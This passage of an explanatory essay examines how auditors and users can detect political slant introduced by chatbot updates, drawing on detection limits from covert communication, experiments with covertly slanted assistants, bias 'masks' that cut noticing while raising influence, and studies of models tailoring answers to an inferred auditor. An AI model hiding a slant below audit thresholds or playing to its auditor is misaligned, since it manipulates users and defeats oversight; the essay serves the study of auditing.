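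Richter and colleagues don't need to know the size or direction of the shift in advance. They give each prompt to the old and new models, score both answers, and let a small neural network, trained on the earlier results, set the next bet. They also add a tolerance that reduces the winnings, so that shifts below a chosen size don't produce a gain. An auditor who considers a one-point shift harmless could use this setting to ignore it.

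Even with sequential testing, detecting a shift takes more answers when the auditor tracks 20 topics instead of one. The auditor can give each topic its own gambler and raise the alarm when the average of their money reaches 20. If only one topic has moved, its gambler has to reach about 400 alone, which takes twice as many answers as reaching 20. The Bonferroni correction requires a similar increase.

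### The limit for any test

In the rent cap example, the gambler's money grows at a typical rate of 0.0032 per answer, and no other way of betting on yes/no scores would grow it faster in the long run. This rate is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one observation gives, on average, for telling two probability distributions apart. For a small shift d from a share of 50%, it is about 2d². A four-point shift gives a rate of 0.0032, and a one-point shift gives 0.0002, one sixteenth as much.

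*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) uses this quantity to prove a limit on what any test can achieve, including tests not yet invented.

1. For the best possible test, the false alarm rate and the chance of a miss add up to 1 minus the total variation distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap.
2. That distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, a result known as Pinsker's inequality.
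3. The divergence adds up over independent observations, so n answers carry n times as much as one.

If the share shifts by d from a known 50%, the false alarm rate and miss rate of any test on n answers add up to at least 1 − d√n. With 100 September answers and a four-point shift, that sum is at least 60%, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate would miss the shift at least 55% of the time. To detect a one-point shift with 5% false alarms and 20% misses, any test needs at least 5,600 answers.

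The bound is loose, so in practice the auditor needs more answers. If the auditor knew the August share exactly and knew that any shift would favour tenants, the best possible test for a one-point shift would take about 15,500 September answers. The ordinary test takes 39,000 from each month, mainly because the auditor has to estimate the August share as well, and partly because the shift could go either way. An auditor who wants to find one-point shifts therefore has to collect tens of thousands of answers or find a score that gets more information from each one.

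Bash and colleagues studied secret radio transmissions, in which a sender tries to reach a receiver while a warden listens and tries to tell the faint signal from ordinary noise. They proved that the sender can secretly transmit a number of bits proportional to the square root of the number of times she uses the channel. If she tries to send more, then over a long enough transmission either the warden almost certainly detects her or the receiver can't read the message reliably. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (2015) extends the result to many channels that carry discrete symbols instead of continuous signals.

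Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, describes a similar "square root law" for messages hidden in files. In his simplest version, which is close to a yes/no score, a file consists of n independent bits, and the hidden message changes how often some of them are 1. If the number of affected bits grows faster than the square root of n, the message becomes detectable in a long enough file. If it grows more slowly, every detector eventually does little better than guessing. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports tests of three real methods for hiding data in digital images against four detectors, and the results followed the law closely.

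None of these studies looked at political slant, so applying them to it is an inference. The answers correspond to the bits, the update to the hidden message and the auditor to the warden. As the last column of the table of three observers shows, when the number of answers rises 200-fold, from 5,000 to a million, the detectable share of altered answers falls by a factor of 14, but the number of altered answers at the threshold rises by the same factor, from 140 to about 2,000. With more monitoring, a slant must be weaker to go unnoticed, but it can still reach more people if the audience is larger. This applies even if the provider is not hiding anything, since an accidental slant is just as hard to find.

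The inference depends on three assumptions:

- The auditor knows the baseline exactly.
- The answers are independent of each other.
- The auditor is watching the quantity that the update changed.

### When more answers don't help

An outside auditor knows the baseline only from the answers they collected before the update. With 5,000 independent August answers, the threshold is still about 2 points even if the auditor collects unlimited answers in September.

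The baseline may also move without an update, for example because the web search finds different pages or because a provider is comparing live traffic from different users. Radio engineers face an equivalent problem when they don't know exactly how loud the background noise is. Tandra and Sahai (2008) showed in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection* that detectors then can't reliably find a signal weaker than a certain level, however long they listen. If an unchanged chatbot's true share can drift anywhere between 48% and 52%, a September share of 52% may or may not reflect an update, and a million more answers would only make the estimate of 52% more precise. Recent work on the square-root law by Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, excludes such lasting uncertainty by assuming that the warden knows the noise level.

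The square root law depends less on the assumption that answers are independent. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* reports that the law still holds when each element of the data depends on the one before it, as neighbouring pixels do in a photograph. For an auditor, dependence between answers mostly means that 5,000 answers provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

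The third assumption fails whenever an update changes something that the score leaves out. If the chatbot still backs the rent cap half the time but now recommends the tenants' federation's report in most of its answers, a score of stated positions will stay at 50% in every batch. The choice of questions matters for the same reason. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proves that for small changes to a model, the power of the best test depends on how far the change moves the probabilities of the answers to a given prompt, relative to their chance variation. Repeating a prompt doesn't help the auditor if the update leaves those probabilities unchanged.

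The limit of 2d² per answer applies only to the yes/no score, and the full text of an answer contains much more information. If an update also changes the chatbot's phrasing, a program that compares whole texts might detect a change after a few dozen answers, but not whether the change was political. Reducing each answer to a yes or no discards most of the evidence of change but, if the scoring is right, keeps the evidence of its political direction.

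Random scoring errors make a shift harder to detect, but collecting more answers can make up for them. If the scorer, whether a person or a program, misreads one answer in ten at random, a four-point shift looks like 3.2 points, and the auditor needs about 1.6 times as many answers to find it. A constant bias does even less harm. If the scorer overstates the share of answers favouring tenants by three points in both August and September, the error cancels out when the auditor subtracts one month's share from the other.

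A scorer's bias distorts the comparison between two versions if it changes along with the chatbot's style. Suppose the September version writes longer answers with the same politics, and the scorer tends to read longer answers as friendlier to tenants, which adds three points. With 5,000 independent answers per version, the auditor has an 85% chance of reporting a shift that never happened. With a million, the false report is practically certain. If the update had also moved the chatbot three points towards landlords, the scorer's bias would cancel out that change, and the auditor would find no shift at any sample size.

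## Whether users notice a slanted assistant

The 28-point threshold for an ordinary user assumes that someone scores every answer. Most people read and use the answers, and form an impression of the assistant as they do. Researchers have studied these impressions by giving people a one-sided assistant without telling them it was slanted, then asking what they thought of it.

### Writing with a one-sided assistant

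Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the US to reply to a post on a mock Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its suggestions one word at a time. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 with a hidden instruction to explain why social media was good or, for another group, why it was bad. The researchers repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence because, in early trials, the model had taken the writer's side when the writer argued strongly against the assigned view.

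The study deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant. Independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences it suggested took the side it was set up to favor. The study had no unslanted assistant for comparison, but if one would have taken each side half the time, the slant raised that share by about 36 percentage points.

Participants then rated whether the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view disagreed, compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted. More than half of the second group still called the suggestions balanced. Both percentages are approximate because the researchers asked participants about their original views only at the end, and the assistant had slightly changed what they remembered.

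Each assistant also moved users' opinions about 0.2 standard deviations towards its side. In a later survey question, 45% of those who had used the assistant that favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. About a third of the people who agreed with the assistant thought it had affected their argument, as did about a fifth of those who did not agree with it.

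If the gap between 10% and 30% also holds for chatbots, complaints about an update that moves answers towards tenants will come mainly from landlords. Because they come from one side, the complaints will be easy to dismiss as partisan.

Members of the same team later tested more political subjects. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in all. According to *Em teste, sugestões de IA em texto influenciam opinião de autores* (Folhapress, 2026), a Brazilian news report on the version published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, the assistant favoured standardised tests in schools in the first experiment. In the second, it opposed the death penalty and votes for people convicted of serious crimes, and favoured genetically modified crops and fracking. In the first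 experiment 30.8% of participants rejected the suggestions, and in the second 35.3% did. Most found them reasonable and balanced.

Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions shifted by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. The second experiment recorded opinions before and after the writing task, so it did not depend on people's memory of their earlier views.

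The team also tested whether telling people about the bias would protect them, warning some participants before they wrote and informing others afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in opinions, even though participants warned in advance did not have to notice the bias themselves. Mor Naaman, one of the Cornell researchers, said that nothing had helped, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*.

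### Conversations with a partisan chatbot

Unlike autocomplete, a chatbot gives whole answers to a person's own questions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats use a chatbot running GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers attached a hidden instruction to every message a participant sent. Depending on the version, the model had to respond as a radical left Democrat, a radical right Republican or, as a control, a neutral US citizen. In the two partisan versions, it also had to avoid the first person and words such as "liberal" or "conservative". The team chose "radical" after comparing several wordings, partly because it hid the bias better.

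Each participant used a chatbot to learn about two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Each also played a mayor dividing spare money among schools, welfare, public safety and veterans, with advice from the chatbot. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut the schools' share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal chatbot cut the public safety share by 6.6 points and raised the schools' share by 5.0.

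One of the published conversations shows why such a slant is hard to see. A Republican asked the conservative version of the chatbot about zoning that allows apartment blocks and got a plain definition. The participant decided to support it because it would help renters. The chatbot agreed that it could, then listed opponents' concerns about crowding, traffic and property values. When the participant replied that it would depend on the location and the rent, the chatbot listed similar objections again. The participant thanked it for raising points they hadn't thought of and dropped their support. Any one of the chatbot's replies could have come from a neutral chatbot, but the last two both ended with the opponents' objections. In the budget task, Fisher and colleagues found that the partisan and control versions used much the same persuasion techniques but stressed different aspects of the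 subject.

After both tasks, the researchers asked whether the AI models had been "biased in any way". Of the 188 people who had talked to a partisan version, 101 said yes, or 54%. The paper's tables also imply that 17 of the 111 people with the control version said yes, or 15%. Some of those 17 may have noticed something real, because on the liberal topics the control version moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left. But if 15% of users would call any chatbot biased, the planted slant accounts for the noticing of a smaller group:

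(0.537 − 0.153) / (1 − 0.153) = 0.45.

So about 45% of the people who would not otherwise have complained did so because of the slant. The question didn't ask which way the chatbot leaned, so some of them may have sensed a bias without knowing its direction.

The 54% share is higher than the 10–30% in the writing experiment, but the wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. Asking people whether suggestions were "reasonable and balanced" encourages them to agree, while asking whether a model was "biased in any way" encourages suspicion.

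Fisher and colleagues also report that people who noticed the bias changed their minds as much as people who didn't, but the evidence for this is weak. They acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to show a difference, and researchers can't assign noticing at random. Their calculation also uses a single term for noticing, which adds the same amount to a person's change of opinion whichever side the chatbot took. If noticing weakened the chatbot's influence, it would reduce shifts to the right in one group and shifts to the left in the other, and a single term can't capture both. Williams-Ceci and colleagues provide better evidence that awareness offers little protection, because they chose who received warnings.

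### Hiding a bias without shrinking it

The studies so far used one strength of slant and presented it in one way. The psychologist Robert Epstein and his co-workers varied how visible the bias was, using search results instead of chatbots. Undecided voters read about two candidates on a simulated search engine that put pages favouring one candidate at the top. The researchers slanted only the order of the pages and left their content unchanged, so the experiments tested source preference.

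Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, reported that biased rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. In one of their experiments, with more than 2,000 people from all 50 US states, 8.6% recognised the bias. According to a later replication by Epstein's group, *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, those people moved further towards the favoured candidate than everyone else. The replication suggests this may be because people trust computers too much. Or the people who read the most results may have been the most likely both to notice the bias and to be persuaded.

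The researchers disguised the bias with a "mask", an item favouring the other candidate placed among the top results. Epstein and Robertson found that a mask could reduce awareness to zero. A later paper from the group, *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, used ordered lists of videos about two Australian politicians. In the slanted groups, 33.0% of people showed some awareness of bias without a mask, and 14.6% did with one. The group's measure of how far voting preferences moved towards the favoured candidate was 51.5% without the mask and 65.6% with it.

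Adding a mask makes a list only slightly less one-sided, but the share of people who noticed the slant fell by more than half, while its influence rose. The size of a slant alone therefore doesn't determine how many users will notice it. A chatbot that adds one good paragraph for landlords may look fairer, even if the rest of its answer leans as far towards tenants as before.

The bias was even harder to notice when people saw it on several platforms. In *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, participants saw similarly biased content on a search engine and two other simulated platforms, and 20 people, 5.48% of those in the groups shown biased content, showed awareness of bias on any of them.

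The search effect has held up in repeated tests. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, ran three new experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries and measured a shift of 39.0% in the replication. Alerts about the ranking bias reduced the shift but didn't remove it. Warnings worked better here than in the autocomplete study, perhaps because people who distrust a ranking can scroll down to other pages, whereas those who distrust an autocomplete suggestion have nothing else to read.

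Epstein worked on all these search and video studies, so a replication by an unconnected group would add more than another of his own. The experiments used simulated platforms and undecided voters, and measured opinions immediately afterward. People with firm views would probably move less, and some of the shift might fade within days. These limitations cast more doubt on the size of the influence than on the low rates of noticing.

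### Two answers side by side

Ordinary people do perceive slant when they compare models' answers side by side and are asked to judge it. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford collected answers from 24 language models to 30 political questions. They showed pairs of answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans and asked them to assess the partisan slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments, in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. According to Stanford's business school, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

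Unlike a person chatting about rent, these readers knew what to look for, because the researchers had asked them about slant before they started reading. They also had two answers to the same question side by side, so they could see when one described the rent cap as a protection and the other as a prohibition.

The researchers also pooled the judgments. Each person made about 18, but each model's answer to each question received about 500, if the comparisons were spread evenly. Pooling can establish a difference that hardly any individual could be sure of. If readers who compare an August answer with a September answer pick September's as the more tenant-friendly only 55% of the time, about 780 such judgments would usually be enough to show that the preference isn't chance.

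Users have none of this help after a model update. They have only old chats to compare with, nobody has told them to look for slant, and nobody combines their impressions with other users' unless the answers are strange enough to spread as screenshots. Two successive versions of a model also probably differ less than rival companies' models do, so even side by side, the effect of an update may be harder to see than the differences that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measured.

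People also tend to stop questioning once they have an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people on difficult questions where the AI's advice was always wrong. Participants could decline to answer, but those with access to the AI almost never did. They were right about a third as often as participants without it, and felt nearly twice as confident. A sceptical reader could in principle have checked those factual errors, but a framing that favours tenants may contain no error to find.

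Asking people how much an assistant affected them is unreliable. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, describes an experiment in which 86% of participants followed Claude's advice but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had influenced their decision. The study was about advice in general, not political slant.

### From a planted slant to a real update

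The experiments show that roughly half or more of users can miss a strong slant, and that the slant moves their opinions anyway. They provide much less evidence about an update that moves an assistant by a few points.

One reason is how often a user would see the slant. In the chat experiment, the hidden instruction applied to every reply. Suppose instead that an update changes the position in 4 of every 100 political answers, and a user asks five political questions over the next month. The chance that at least one answer has changed is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. Even if half of the users who saw a changed answer noticed something wrong, they would be about 9% of all users, a smaller share than the 15% who called the control chatbot biased.

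An update could also slightly tilt the framing of every answer. Every user would then be exposed to the slant, but it would be much weaker than that of a chatbot playing a radical. No experiment described here tested that case.

The participants also had never used an earlier version of the assistant. They judged whether it was slanted, while a user might notice after an update that it had changed. Noticing a change could be easier, since regular users get to know an assistant's manner, and many people noticed when ChatGPT became more flattering in April 2025. It could also be harder, since political questions come up rarely and a user may have last asked one weeks ago. Jakesch and colleagues point out that their participants used the assistant only once, while people use deployed products over long periods. Long use gives people more chances to notice a slant, but also more time to get used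 to it.

The missing evidence is easier to describe with a formula. Let P(d) be the share of users who report bias when the assistant has a slant of size d:

$$P(d) = g + (1 - g)\,F(d)$$

- g is the share who report bias even when there is none.
- F(d) is the share of everyone else who notice a slant of size d. It starts at zero and rises as the slant grows.

Fisher and colleagues' data give g, about 15%, and one value of F, about 45%, for a strong slant. Suppose that slant measured 40 points, a made-up figure. If noticing grows in proportion to the size of the slant, about 4.5% of the remaining users would notice a four-point shift. If it grows with the square root of the size, about 14% would. If people notice nothing until a slant reaches 20 points, none would. All three curves fit the same two measurements, so we cannot tell from the experiments which one is right, if any.

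### What an experiment on size would need

To find the curve, researchers would have to plant slants of several sizes. To apply it to updates, they would also have to let participants get used to the assistant before changing it. One possible design gives everyone the same assistant for two weeks and then assigns each person at random to one of these groups:

| Group | What changes after two weeks | What the group is for |
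|---|---|---|
| No update | Nothing | Counts people who report a change anyway |
| Style update | Longer answers with the same politics | Counts people who mistake a new style for a slant |
| Small slants | A shift of 2, 4 or 8 points, to the left or right | Covers sizes that a provider might produce by accident |
| Large slants | A shift of 20 or 40 points, to the left or right | Checks the results against earlier experiments |

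The researchers couldn't assume that their instruction to the model would produce a slant of the intended size. They would have to collect thousands of answers from each version and measure how far it had moved, and they would need separate versions for positions, framing and sources. They should also record every answer each participant saw, because two people in the four-point group could see quite different numbers of altered answers.

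The questions should start with an open one about whether the assistant seemed different, since that is closest to what an ordinary user might remark on unprompted. A direct question about political bias can follow, and then one about its direction, because someone who reports a lean to the left after a shift to the right has not detected the shift.

Such an experiment would need many participants to test small slants. If a four-point shift raised the share reporting bias from 15% to 19%, each group would need about 1,400 people to detect that increase with 80% power. Fisher and colleagues had about 94 in each partisan group. Testing five sizes of slant in two directions, plus the two comparison groups, would take nearly 17,000 participants for a single form of slant, or somewhat fewer if the groups with large slants were smaller. Combining the left and right versions would bring the total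 below 10,000 but give a less precise answer about whether people overlook a slant they agree with.

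## How well political slant can be measured

To plant or report a four-point slant, researchers or auditors would need a way of scoring answers that is accurate to within four points. The sample-size calculations assumed such a method. Every scoring method makes errors, and an auditor can't detect a shift smaller than those errors unless the errors are the same before and after the update.

Auditors score slant in four main ways. They give the model a political questionnaire, have people or another language model rate its free-text answers, send it pairs of requests that differ only in political side, or count the outlets it cites.

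### Questionnaires

Many audits use a quiz written for humans. The most common is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Each has four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The scorer turns each answer into a number, with a sign that depends on whether agreeing is the left-wing or the right-wing answer. The numbers add up to a position on an economic scale, from left to right, and a social one, from libertarian to authoritarian.

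Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues started much of the criticism of this method with *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They found that 10 of 12 earlier studies had forced the model to pick one of the four options. When they gave the test to ten models without forcing them, no model gave a usable answer to more than 76% of the propositions, and three of the four GPT models gave none. Of 100 unusable answers that the researchers read, 63 argued both sides and only 6 were refusals. An auditor who forces such a model to choose records a position that its users would rarely see.

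Small changes of wording also moved the scores. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion of the propositions instead of asking how it "perceives" them, its economic score went from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. This shift was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions, but its scores stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart with every wording.

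Those models are old, but newer ones have a similar problem. In 2026, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared multiple-choice scores with scores for matching free-text answers. The two fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent basis for large comparisons, citing evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. This defence is compatible with the criticism because the test seems to be a fair guide to the direction of a model's lean but a poor guide to its size, which an auditor needs to measure to detect a four-point shift.

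Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, tried to make the answers steadier. With an ordinary prompt, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer from "no" to "yes" when they reworded a statement that innocent people need not fear state security measures. Their alternative has four steps:

1. Show the model 60 policy questions together with the yes or no answers of one Swiss member of parliament.
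2. Ask the question of interest and record the probability that the model gives to "yes".
3. Repeat this with the other members' answers and average the probabilities.
4. Subtract the share of members who really said yes. The remainder is the model's bias on that question.

This bias score varied less over 50 rewordings of each question than the score from an ordinary prompt, but a steady score can still be inaccurate. OLMo, another open model, answered "no" in all 1,222 trials before its makers had trained it to follow instructions, and an auditor could learn nothing about its politics from those answers. The method also measures how well a model predicts Swiss politicians, and a chatbot that does this well could still give slanted advice on rent caps.

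### Who the model takes the auditor to be

A questionnaire's result also depends on who appears to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all six leaned left on all three. They then took the 500 questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most in Pew Research Center surveys, and counted how often each model's answer was closer to the Democrats'.

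| How the question began | Share of answers closer to Democrats, by model |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" | 14–43% |

In a separate test, the researchers asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. When the questioner gave no introduction, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time, not far below the 87% for a self-described progressive. When asked to describe the questioner, they said a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits partly measure models' agreement with the presumed auditor.

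Pleasing an imagined academic seems to explain only part of the models' left lean. The researchers also introduced the asker as a student, a retiree and an ordinary American filling in a survey. The student got the same answers as the anonymous auditor, and the other two got answers slightly further right. The largest of these shifts was less than a tenth of the shift for a conservative Republican. If most of the lean came from pleasing an academic, the retiree should have got quite different answers. The researchers also acknowledge that the models' accounts of what the asker wants may have little to do with how the models produce their answers.

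Even a partial effect can mislead someone who is tracking updates. If an update made a model adapt less to whoever is asking, the auditor's score would move right, because the model would adjust less to a presumed academic. Conservative users would see its answers move left, because it would also adjust less to them. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend repeating every audit with several stated identities, which would reveal these opposite shifts.

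Instructions can move a model's answers even further. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven models system prompts describing 12 political characters, from moderate to radical, and collected 63,700 answers to a 70-question quiz. The choice of character explained about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the choice of model explained less than 3% of either.

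These percentages depend on what the researchers chose to vary, so they don't show that all models have much the same politics. The researchers chose characters that span the political spectrum, which they admit partly explains the high share for characters. They also cite an experiment by Sakhawat and colleagues that kept the character fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording, where the model accounted for more than 90% of the variation. An auditor who sends identical prompts every month varies neither the character nor the wording, so these add little error to the comparison. More important for updates, editing a system prompt can move a model's answers much further than switching to a rival company's model.

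### Rating free-text answers

Free-text audits let the model answer as it would for a user. Researchers write scoring rules, test them on a sample of answers, and have people or an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) apply them to the rest. Two scorers usually rate the same answers independently so that the researchers can check how often they agree.

Trained people often disagree about political slant. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts labelled each answer as neutral or not, then labelled the political lean of those that weren't neutral. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.72 on neutrality and 0.65 on lean. The researchers had set a minimum of 0.67, so agreement on lean fell just short. When experts disagree about an answer, there is no agreed label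 to check an LLM judge against.

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two LLM judges gave the same label to 93.9% of 27,828 answers. Their scores for the position taken differed by three points or more on 806 answers, and 507 of those were about gun control. An auditor using these judges could therefore trust a small shift on guns less than a small shift on most other topics. The choice of judge can also change a study's main result. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured how often open-weight models switched sides when a contested term in the question changed, and found rates from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which single judge scored the answers.

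Judges can also agree with one another while sharing the same error. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, used three LLM judges from different companies, whose agreement was high, at 0.84 to 0.91 on a scale similar to alpha. The researchers then gave the judges three test answers, one written to lean left, one to lean right and one to be balanced. On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the judges gave the left-leaning answer 50.1 on average, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. If the judges score a truly balanced answer at 15.5, then Claude's average of 24.8 on this benchmark is a much weaker left lean than it appears. But the test included only one balanced answer, which may itself have leaned left.

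### Paired requests and covert framing

Knight's complaint about Vance and Newsom rested on two requests that were supposed to differ only in political side. Researchers use the same method with many pairs of requests. The method doesn't require an agreed definition of a neutral answer, because the scorer only compares how the model treats the two sides.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, built such a test at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. It has 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on opposite sides, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. The model gets the same requests about both subjects in a pair, some asking for a favourable answer and some for a critical one. An LLM judge then scores the answers in two ways:

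- **Sentiment Consistency.** The judge reads both answers together and looks for 38 techniques of slanted writing, such as adding caveats to only one side or leaving out context that would help the other. It records no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
- **Helpfulness Consistency.** The judge reads each answer separately and records whether it is helpful, partly helpful or unhelpful.

The researchers use two scores because a model can do well on either one alone and still answer badly. A model that hedges every answer treats both sides alike but helps neither. A model that writes any propaganda it is asked for helps both sides, but its answers are manipulative.

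One of their examples shows what a questionnaire would miss. They asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and then Islam. It listed ten harms of Christianity and blamed the religion's teachings and institutions. For Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered to discuss particular laws and movements, blaming patriarchal interpretations rather than the religion. Neither answer takes a political position, and either could pass as reasonable alone. Similarly, a chatbot might write of a rent cap that "the cap would protect tenants, although it may slow building" and of a tax cut for landlords that "the cut may widen inequality, although it would encourage building". Both sentences give an argument on each side, but the first starts with the policy's benefit and the second with its drawback, a difference that a count of positions would not detect.

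The method has weaknesses for measuring small shifts. Some differences between paired answers may be accurate, since Obama and Reagan did different things. Sentiment Consistency also doesn't show which side a model favours, so the score could stay the same if an update turned a left slant into an equally strong right slant. A judge could record direction as well, because the researchers' list of techniques identifies the side each one helps. GPT-5.5 was the judge for the published scores, including its own, though the ranking of the models held with other judges.

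### Counting cited outlets

To score source preference, an auditor collects the links in each answer, looks up each outlet in a list that rates outlets from left to right, and compares the average rating or the share of links on each side before and after the update. Two people using the same list should get nearly the same score, which isn't true of framing.

Most of the difficulty comes from the list, which rates outlets, so a balanced article in a left-leaning newspaper counts as left-leaning. Court rulings, official statistics and trade bodies may have no rating, yet they may supply most of the links in an answer about rent caps. The sham local news sites that NPR found in ChatGPT's answers would be missing from any list compiled before they existed. A plain count also gives a link in the first sentence the same weight as one at the end, although the experiments on search rankings suggest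 that order matters.

High-quality sources don't guarantee that an answer is politically neutral either. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* scores source quality separately from neutrality, and an answer could cite five excellent reports that all support the tenants.

Finally, the count covers only answers that show their sources. The February 2025 instruction to Grok also affected which outlets it left out, and an auditor can identify those only by knowing which ones a previous version cited.

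### Why GPT-5.5 scored 80%

In June 2026 The Washington Post published a test that ranked GPT-5.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, as the most slanted of six models. According to *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), the Post took its questions from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall and sent them through the API with an instruction to answer in no more than 30 words at the reading level of a 14- or 15-year-old. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The headline figure of 80% is the share of GPT-5.5's answers that contained only left-leaning arguments, or 24 of 30.

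The Post also asked each question five times and had an OpenAI model mark the answers, which agreed with the reporter's marking in 98% of cases. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results for the other models. These results do not agree well with the paired tests that Phan and colleagues ran on the same three models.

| Measure | What it counts | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
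|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Post's test | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (lower is more balanced) | 80% | 7% | 40% |
| Sentiment Consistency, from Phan and colleagues | Similar framing of paired subjects (higher is more balanced) | 38.0% | 40.5% | 25.2% |
| Helpfulness Consistency, from Phan and colleagues | Equally full help with both sides' subjects (higher is better) | 76.3% | 72.8% | 71.5% |
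| Even-handedness, a test by Anthropic that Phan and colleagues ran | Same treatment of opposing requests (higher is more balanced) | 90% | 91% | 53% |

The Post's test puts GPT-5.5 and Gemini 73 points apart, but the other three measures put them within 4 points of each other. Grok ranks in the middle on the Post's test and last on the other three.

All four results could be correct, because the tests measure different things. The Post asked open questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, and counted the arguments within each short answer, so a model that picks a side scores badly. The paired tests ask a model to do work for each side and compare the results, so a model that takes the left's side on open questions can still score well if it helps both sides equally. Gemini's results suggest the reverse can also happen. It nearly always gave the Post both sides' arguments, but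 it framed paired subjects about as unevenly as GPT-5.5 did.

OpenAI told the Post that it couldn't replicate the findings. *does chatgpt really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, did get similar results with the Post's instructions. It then removed the instructions one step at a time and used newer language models to grade the answers.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5's answers with only left-leaning arguments |
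|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | About 80% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% |
| Also without questions about fringe positions | 15.8% |

The fringe questions included one about conquering territory for its resources. The LessWrong writer kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats held the left-leaning view and at least 30% of Republicans held the right-leaning one. A different cut-off would give a different final figure, but the drop from 80% to 34% did not come from selecting questions.

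The measured slant also depends heavily on what the judges count. In the last group in the same post, 15.8% of answers contained only left-leaning arguments, but 72.6% showed some preference for the left when the judges included answers that presented both sides. GPT-5.5 therefore leans left in 16%, 73% or 80% of its answers, depending on the definition and the conditions. None of these figures is a good estimate of ChatGPT's slant, and the Post's 30-word limit is particularly unlike ordinary use. Anthropic made that objection about Claude, which it said usually has more room for context.

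### When a wrong score can still track a change

An auditor can correctly measure how far a model has moved even with a method that misjudges how far it leans, provided the error is constant, because subtracting the old score from the new one cancels it. The absolute error, which is the error in a single score, determines whether an auditor can call a model left-leaning or compare it with a rival. Only the relative error, which is the change in that error from one version to the next, affects the measured shift. If Khetan and Khetan's judges score everything 15.5 points too far left, they will still measure a four-point move correctly. Bućan and colleagues rely on this when they study how far models move from their starting points, without making claims about where those points really lie.

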